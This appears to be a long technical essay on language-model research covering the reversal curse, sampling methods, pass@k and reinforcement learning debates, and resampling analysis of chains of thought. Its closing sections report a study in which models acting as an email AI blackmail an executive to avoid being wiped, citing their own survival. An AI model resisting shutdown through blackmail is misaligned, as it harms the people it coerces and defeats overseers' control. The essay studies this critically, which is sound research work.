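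The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single attention layer. Let Y(t, s) be how strongly the presence of token s supports predicting token t. When the network trains on "A is B" from left to right, A is already in the input when it predicts B, so training raises Y(B, A). Answering a question about B with A depends on Y(A, B), which training never changes because B is not yet in the input when the network predicts A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simple case the forward answer becomes certain while the reverse answer stays no better than a guess.

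*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a text-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch. LLaDA is a transformer without the causal mask. In training, a program blanks out a random share of the tokens and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with only blanks, fills them all in, blanks out some of them again (usually those to which it gave the lowest probability) and repeats.

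Nie and colleagues asked models for the line before or after a given line in 496 pairs from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o got 82.7% of the following lines and 34.3% of the preceding ones, while LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. Nie and colleagues say that LLaDA "effectively addresses" the reversal curse, but its two scores are close mainly because it did much worse than GPT-4o on following lines. LLaDA beat Qwen2.5 on preceding lines by only 4.4 percentage points, or about 22 pairs, and the two models were trained on different texts.

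Jeon and colleagues ran a fairer test by fine-tuning five models on the same facts, stated in one direction. The facts came from T-REx, a collection of statements about entities, and from a list of parents and children. The last column gives the range over two versions of the test, one where the answer in training was the child and one where it was the parent.

| Model | Reads | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed | Parents and children, reversed |
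|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | both ways | 92.3% | 81.5% | 43.7–48.3% |
| Dream 7B | both ways | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0–54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 6.9–15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.0–3.0% |

Dream is especially informative because its developers built it by converting Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model, starting from Qwen2.5's weights, yet it reverses facts that Qwen2.5 almost never reverses. The paper also concludes from Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, that such models don't automatically avoid the problem. But the test allowed only 32 tokens per answer, which leaves little room to reason. With more tokens, a model might list possible people, recall the fact about each in the trained direction and then reverse it in its own text.

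Filling in blanks doesn't fully explain the difference. Training on "? is B" teaches the network to recover A when B is to the right of the blank, but the reversed question, "B is ?", puts B to the left. Jeon and colleagues argue that both cases use the same stored number, Y(A, B). In their one-layer network, B adds α × Y(A, B) to the logit of A, where α is the attention from the blank to B. With the common positional encoding RoPE, B's position affects α but not Y(A, B). The network can therefore use what it learned from "? is B" to answer the reversed question, provided that the blank still attends to B.

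This suggests that changing only the positional encoding should change how well a network reverses facts. Jeon and colleagues tested that on ten-token sequences, using one-layer networks trained only on the forward order. With RoPE, the network got 43% of the reversed questions right. With an encoding that adds position information to the token's vector, which makes the stored number depend on position, it got 12%. With ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance, it got almost 100%. All three networks were nearly perfect in the forward direction. They had the same data, size and training method, so here the architecture changed what the network could do with a fact it had learned.

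The large diffusion models are less clear evidence about architecture, because they differ from Llama and Qwen in both the attention mask and the training task. Training also affects the curse when the architecture stays the same. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once normally and once with the order reversed but names left intact. The reversed text puts B before A, so ordinary next-token prediction raises Y(A, B). With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. *The Reversal Curse* found that neither extra paraphrases nor examples of other facts in both orders helped, presumably because the added text never gave the tested facts in the other order.

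Removing the causal mask doesn't guarantee success either. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) taught LLaDA facts such as "A's parent is B". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25% of the time. The paper treats this as the reversal curse, but LLaDA also scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B and so doesn't reverse anything. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the new wording. Their remedy, which masks whole names together and adds some reversed facts, raised the three low scores by only one to four points.

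Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled text diffusion up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that the original LLaDA was behind strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5, and cites studies in which diffusion models did better when data was scarce and had to be repeated in training. A diffusion model can therefore be better at reversing facts but worse overall.

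### What the training history adds

A finished model does not show how its behaviour developed during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this history is the main thing missing from current explanations. They write that asking why a model gave a particular output can help a company check its product, but a science of AI should ask why the model developed the behaviour. An explanation of the training process would apply to every model the process produces. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. So far, researchers routinely predict only the loss.

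This kind of work relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Sean Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how models learn to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability appeared after about 1,000 training steps in the Pythia family of open models. At about the same time, certain attention heads in the smallest model began to attend from "lamb" to "marinated". Disabling these heads reduced the ability at checkpoints saved after it appeared, but made no difference at earlier ones.

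This is better evidence than the timing alone, because many things change in a network at once. It still doesn't show that the heads specialise in separating meanings. Trott notes that disabling them never removed the ability completely, especially in larger models, where other heads do similar work. In small models the heads may simply attend to the previous word.

Checkpoints can also show that a component mattered more earlier in training, or never mattered as much, than one would think from the final weights alone. Biderman and colleagues recall that researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to a single category. Those neurons turned out to harm performance, and a later study explained them as leftovers from early training. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, as models get better at learning from examples in the prompt, but a model relies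 on them less for a task once it has memorized that task in its weights.

To show that an early change caused a later one, researchers have to alter the training. Biderman and colleagues describe a study of language models in which internal structure that tracks syntax appeared suddenly, shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. The study's researchers changed when that structure formed and confirmed that it caused the jump.

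Training also involves chance. Trott describes a comparison of models that had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. Their predictions became more alike early on, then diverged. The larger models slowly converged again, while the smaller ones converged less, or more slowly. A difference between two trained networks may therefore come from their random starting weights rather than their architecture or data, which is why Michaelov and colleagues trained six copies of each architecture.

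A model's final weights determine what it does, which is one objection to making its training history central. Two networks with the same architecture and weights would give the same probabilities for every text, however differently they were trained. Someone who fully understood the weights could therefore predict the model without knowing its history. But nobody understands them that well, and the weights don't show what different training would have produced. Berglund and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because its training text seldom mentioned her before him, but they couldn't check because they didn't know what GPT-4 had trained on.

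## What can be learned by changing how text is sampled?

Changing the sampling code is about the easiest experiment to run on a language model. The weights don't change, so the network still gives the same probabilities for the same text, and only the rule for choosing among the tokens is new. Once that rule picks a different token, the text changes, and so do the later probabilities. On Hacker News, crystal_revenge recommended this experiment along with examining the model's internals.

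### Temperature and cut-offs

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The temperature formula then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At temperature zero the code takes the top token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

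Top-k with k = 2 drops the third token at all these temperatures. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 drops it at temperature 1, because the first two tokens add up to 0.91. It then rescales those two to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 they add up to only 0.81, so the third token stays. A newer rule, min-p, keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p keeps the third token at temperature 1, where the cut-off is 0.067, but drops it at temperature 0.5, where the cut-off is 0.087.

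*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that top-k ignores how spread out the probabilities are. If one token has 99% of the probability, top-k with k set to 40 still keeps 39 bad ones, and if hundreds of tokens would be reasonable, it excludes most of them. Top-p and min-p change how many tokens they keep depending on the distribution.

Without a cut-off, the code will sometimes pick nonsense, because softmax gives every token some probability. If the nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a text of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of containing none. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is one that could really come next. The architecture helps to explain why this works,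 and they also used one of its features, the softmax bottleneck (the limit on the rank of the output table), to identify some such tokens without a threshold.

### Why likely text repeats itself

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p. It found that searching for highly probable continuations produced bland, incoherent or repetitive text, even though training raises the probability of human writing. Part of the reason applies to any random process. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 100 flips is 100 heads, but hardly any real series is all heads.

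Repetition became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with models that write long chains of thought. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and the smaller ones looped more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

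Pipis and colleagues' most informative comparison was between a student model and the teacher whose reasoning it had trained on. With greedy decoding, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while the teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so some of the student's probabilities must be wrong. The researchers also cut one of the student's texts just before it began to loop and had the teacher continue it, again with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress, so the text before the cut hadn't made the loop inevitable.

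They reproduced one likely mechanism in small networks trained to find a path through a graph with five branches. In the training data, the path took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A network that hasn't learned to identify the correct branch will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most probable single move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly, even though the path usually went forward in the training data. In a real chain of thought, the equivalent of going back might be restating a fact from the question.

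A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, and model providers usually recommend settings between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). But it doesn't correct the probabilities. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students almost stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. The comparison with the teacher showed that the sampling rule was only part of the cause, which raising the temperature alone would not have revealed.

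### What models write without a prompt

Another experiment is to leave out the prompt, since a prompt restricts what a model produces. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 was given only the marker for the start of a text. If the code always picks the most likely token, the model produces a multiple-choice arithmetic question. The likely reason is exercise material in the training data, as with the quiz answers that a Hacker News commenter noticed.

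Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) describes a larger study that prompted models with openings such as "Actually," or a single full stop, without the usual chat markers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models produced more fiction and other literary text, DeepSeek models more religious text, and Qwen models many exam questions. These patterns persisted when the researchers changed the opening words or the method of labelling topics. When the output degenerated into repetition, Llama sometimes produced links to real people's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

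The links probably came from the training data, so this kind of sampling can expose privacy problems that benchmarks miss. Inferring the general make-up of the training data is harder, because post-training also changes what a model tends to write. A model that writes about programming half the time may not have had a training set that was half programming. The method can also miss kinds of text that were in the training data. JetMoE's developers have said that they added instruction data late in pretraining, but the model's most probable text from an empty prompt is ordinary C code. That is only one text, though, and a few thousand random samples would give a fairer picture of the distribution.

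### Many attempts at the same problem

Repeated sampling also shows how often a model can solve a problem. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds with probability p = 0.02 on each attempt has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Its score can therefore be very low at pass@1 and nearly perfect at pass@256.

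This score led to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 60%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 60%, so whether the training improved the model depends on how many attempts it gets.

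In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The researchers concluded that this training makes existing lines of reasoning more frequent but doesn't add new ones.

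Two further experiments strengthened the conclusion. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's output, which might explain the lower pass@k. The researchers therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but its pass@k was still lower. They also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

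Their argument that the reasoning was already in the base model is less secure. They had both models answer two AIME problems and found that the base model gave the trained model's responses a high average probability per token. But a response can have a high average and still be one that the base model would never produce in practice, because a few of its tokens are very unlikely. For example, the base model might give ten tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of only 1% each. If those ten had instead been near certain, perplexity, the usual measure of the average, would change by only about 5%, but the response as a whole would be 10²⁰ times more probable.

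### Lucky guesses and lost problems

Critics of this conclusion have mostly objected to the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given answer right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outscored its base model at every k up to 1,024.

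Rewarding a model only for its final answer can also improve its reasoning. Suppose that half of its sampled attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and half use faulty reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.6. Sound attempts average 0.3 above that and faulty ones 0.3 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common, even though some faulty attempts are rewarded.

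Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, however. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. On the AIME, they found one for 5 of 6 problems, not counting one unclear case. These samples are small, but the base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests and luck rarely helps.

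Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this implies. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the chance of success per attempt, p, is probably near 1/8. At that value, pass@256 is already 1 to about 15 decimal places. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces and lower pass@256 on other problems. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training set raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

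They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Chance could explain some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A better test was to train only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, lowering the probability of those attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model, but on three other benchmarks the gain was less than half a point. So reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves, at least slightly, even if the standard recipe usually doesn't.

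Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, broke down the gains of 20 published models over the original models they were trained from, which already wrote long chains of thought. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in scores came from changes in how often the models finished in time. With the full length used in training, the models gained an average of 2.6 percentage points on physics problems by being right more often once finished, 1.7 by finishing more often, and 0.3 by solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed just five. In most of the others, the original model also found the answer when given more attempts.

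### Is a rare ability an ability?

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as "new". Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it has less than a 1% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning creates new composite abilities by improving simple ones.

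However, a model that has learned to solve the parts of a problem can't always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems in which each part needed the previous answer. When earlier training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When it had included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that an earlier study had found the opposite. In controlled experiments with artificial reasoning tasks, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

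For the published models of up to about 32 billion parameters that these researchers studied, I am fairly confident that most of the gain comes from solving the same problems more reliably.

 Their results can't rule out that longer or more varied training adds more.

### Sharpening whole texts

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better sampling rule might do the same without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by raising the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescaling, which makes probable texts even more probable. This has a different effect from lowering the temperature to 1/α.

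Suppose that a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has two equally likely ones, so the three complete texts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α = 4, the text beginning with A gets a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the two beginning with B get 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 between them. A therefore comes first 61% of the time. A temperature of 1/4 works on the first token alone and compares 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 with 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so A comes first only 16% of the time. In general, the two methods give a first token x these weights, where y runs over all the continuations:

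whole texts: Σ p(x, y)^α

token by token: (Σ p(x, y))^α

Low temperature favours a token that many mediocre continuations could follow. Power sampling, as Karan and Du call their method, favours one that leads to a few very probable continuations, which may help with reasoning if a promising first step has one good way forward. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) gives the power-sampling weight as the low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for the quality of the continuations. In the example, the factor is 1 for A and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for B, so B's weight is 0.1296 × 0.125 = 0.0162, as before.

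Nobody can add up all the continuations of a real text, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]),

where q is the probability that rewriting from that position would produce the version in question. Only ratios matter, so the impossible sum over all texts cancels out. After ten such attempts the model writes the next block.

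The scores below are the percentages of problems solved when the model gives one final answer per problem. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains advanced science questions. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
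| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. With several attempts per problem, it also beat reinforcement learning on MATH500, because its answers stayed varied. But lowering the temperature alone produced about three quarters of Qwen's gain on MATH500. The large lead on Phi's programming score is weak evidence for power sampling, since reinforcement learning on mathematics had made Phi worse at programming.

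The method also generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows with answer length if the block size is fixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reduces the delay by developing several candidate texts in parallel instead of repeatedly rewriting one.

### A few borrowed tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, 120 from AIME, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The model solved 10.0% of them per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after. Power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding. It helped on MATH-500, but across three base models it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Long answers seem to be part of the problem, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The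 result applies to one configuration with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's probabilities.

The same researchers then ran both models at once. The base model wrote the text, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top tokens differed and the code used the trained model's token. This raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised the score to 13.2% alone. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own top token wherever the models disagreed raised it to 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

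Those choices were more than signs of reflection, because a word like "Wait" helps only in the right place. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted it into the base model's text by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%. A borrowed token also affects the text after it. The mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's, although the base model wrote 96% of their tokens.

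With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though the lead over the base model could be chance. This suggests that a trained model's own pass@k can understate what it has learned, because the training that taught it useful choices also made its output less varied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

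### What building the loop teaches

roadside_picnic's test of an engineer's competence was the ability to implement speculative decoding. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used it to make a large model two to three times faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single forward pass. This saves time because a transformer computes the probabilities for every position in a text at once, whereas writing the tokens itself would take the large model one pass each.

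Remarkably, the output has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written everything. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the small model's. The small model proposes x, and the code accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The chance that the code proposes and accepts x is therefore

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(q(x), p(x)).

If it rejects the proposal, the code samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), the amount by which the small model underrates each token. These amounts add up to exactly the probability of a rejection, so a replacement contributes max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the chance of getting x. Adding the two routes gives

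min(q(x), p(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

In the earlier example, the large model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the small model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their probabilities of being drafted and accepted are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.09, which leaves a 0.27 chance of rejection. The small model underrated only the first token, so that token is always the replacement, which brings its total probability to 0.4 + 0.27 = 0.67. After a rejection the code discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one.

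Someone who implements this algorithm learns that a model generates text by running a network in a loop, that the network can score a whole text in parallel, and that a small model can predict much of what a large one would write. But the proof holds for any distribution p, whether the probabilities come from a transformer, an older kind of network or a giant lookup table, so amelius was right that the algorithm itself reveals nothing about how a model reasons.

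roadside_picnic was right that the skill is useful for experiments, however. The one with borrowed tokens also runs two models side by side and decides at every step whose token to use, and somebody who can write one loop can write the other. The difference is that speculative decoding leaves the model's behaviour unchanged by design, while the experiment changes it on purpose.

Speculative decoding also shows a limit of sampling. It uses two networks, yet no number of samples could distinguish its text from text generated by the large model alone. Samples show which outputs a distribution contains and roughly how common they are, unless they are too rare to turn up, but many different computations can produce the same distribution. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes a model's final output probabilities but leaves its internal representations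 of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged, and the claim about representations can't be checked from samples alone.

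## What does resampling show about why a model decided something?

Sampling whole answers shows how often a model reaches each result, but not which part of its reasoning led to it. To find that out, researchers keep the beginning of a chain of thought, have the model regenerate the rest many times, and see how the results change as they keep more of the original. roadside_picnic recommended a similar experiment on Hacker News.

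*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for every sentence of a chain. To test sentence 13, for example, the program keeps sentences 1 to 13 and generates 100 continuations. It then keeps sentences 1 to 12 and generates another 100, with the model writing a new sentence 13 each time. Some new sentences mean much the same as the old one and reveal little about its importance, so the program leaves those continuations out before comparing the final answers in the two sets. The continuations that include the original sentence 13 also serve as the comparison for sentence 14, so 100 per sentence are enough.

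The importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, where a runs over the possible answers:

importance = Σₐ p_without(a) × ln[p_without(a) / p_with(a)].

Suppose the model gets the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the sentence only raises the rate from 50% to 53%, the importance is about 0.002. The measure is zero if the sentence changes nothing and positive whether it helps or harms.

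Small values are hard to measure. Even if a sentence has no effect and the chance of a right answer stays at 50%, two sets of 100 continuations will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, and the average divergence will be about 0.01. Researchers therefore usually average over many sentences of the same kind.

### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and went back to an earlier step, affected the answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

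An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations as most important. Resampling ranks them lower because a model that has planned a calculation will usually carry it out, so replacing one line of the working changes little. Under the older method, the model has to answer immediately, so it can't benefit from a plan it hasn't yet carried out.

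In one of the problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the importance of that sentence, because the model still had to do the whole conversion.

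The researchers also checked the resampling results against the network's internals by blocking all attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. These changes had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) later found that such attention scores predicted labelled links between reasoning steps no better than choosing the most recent steps did. The labels describe how the text fits together, which may differ from what the network uses, but the attention results add little support to the resampling results.

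### Forking tokens

A single token can also change the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls such a token a forking token. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer a question. At each token in the answer, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each.

In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. When its response was resampled from points before the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, and almost all samples continuing from there answered Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. Other forks were less obvious, such as one in a grade-school mathematics problem where the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

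A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the texts for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for exam questions from many subjects, 27% for grade-school mathematics and none for a simple coin-flip task. The paper concludes that a single different token would often lead a language model to a very different answer.

With 30 samples, however, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 9 points, so the curve of outcomes jumps around even where nothing has changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with up to 1,000 samples per position, which reduces the error to less than 2 points. Most of the jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with sharp changes at a few forks. So the forks are real, but the text between them matters less than it appears to with small samples. *Fork-Think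 with Confidence* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch, found that 83% of its forks on one set of contest problems came during or just after a key reasoning step, often at a variable or an operator.

### Why did the model choose blackmail?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a case where the stated reason matters more than the answer. Anthropic researchers devised the scenario, in which a model acts as Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at five o'clock, that only an executive named Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose Kyle, and their reasoning includes sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

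The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The first results showed little difference between kinds of sentence. One likely reason is that the model often writes a removed idea again. If the program deletes the sentence in which the model plans to threaten Kyle, the emails and the earlier reasoning that led to the plan are still there, and the model may write the same plan a few sentences later. The measured effect is then small even if the plan is essential.

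To deal with this, the researchers kept removing the idea. After each regeneration, the program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, the program cuts the text there and regenerates. This repeats until the idea no longer appears. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

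Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of two to four percentage points from even odds. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect. The paper concludes that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalizations than causes, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage over Kyle and planning to use it.

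The result for planning is less convincing than it looks, because the recalculated measure selects continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation that never again mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the deleted sentence contributed. This selection could also exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences, if the models are more likely to accept the shutdown in texts that never mention survival. The near-zero effect measured for those sentences is therefore more credible. The labelling also did not define self-preservation narrowly, since a plan that emphasized survival counted as self-preservation. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate either.

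Both measures depend on when two sentences count as similar. The program uses a separate language model to convert each sentence into a vector, then compares the vectors. The cut-off is the median similarity in the dataset, so half the pairs will always count as different. A different cut-off could change both measures, but it would reverse the ranking only if it affected self-preservation sentences quite differently from the others. Two sentences with opposite meanings can also get a high similarity score if they share most of their words. Resilience has a further problem because an early sentence has more text after it in which the program may find a match.

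### What a null effect means

If removing a sentence doesn't change the outcome, the model didn't need to write it to reach that outcome. Anyone who quotes "My survival takes precedence" as the reason for the blackmail therefore needs other evidence. But the threat of shutdown may still have mattered, because the emails about the wipe were in the prompt for every continuation. To test the threat itself, someone would have to change the emails, for instance to say that the company will keep Alex running, and see whether the blackmail rate falls.

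Removing a sentence can also have no effect because something else is enough to produce the same action. If a chain contains two good reasons for an action, removing either one may change nothing, so testing them one at a time could make both look irrelevant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle this.

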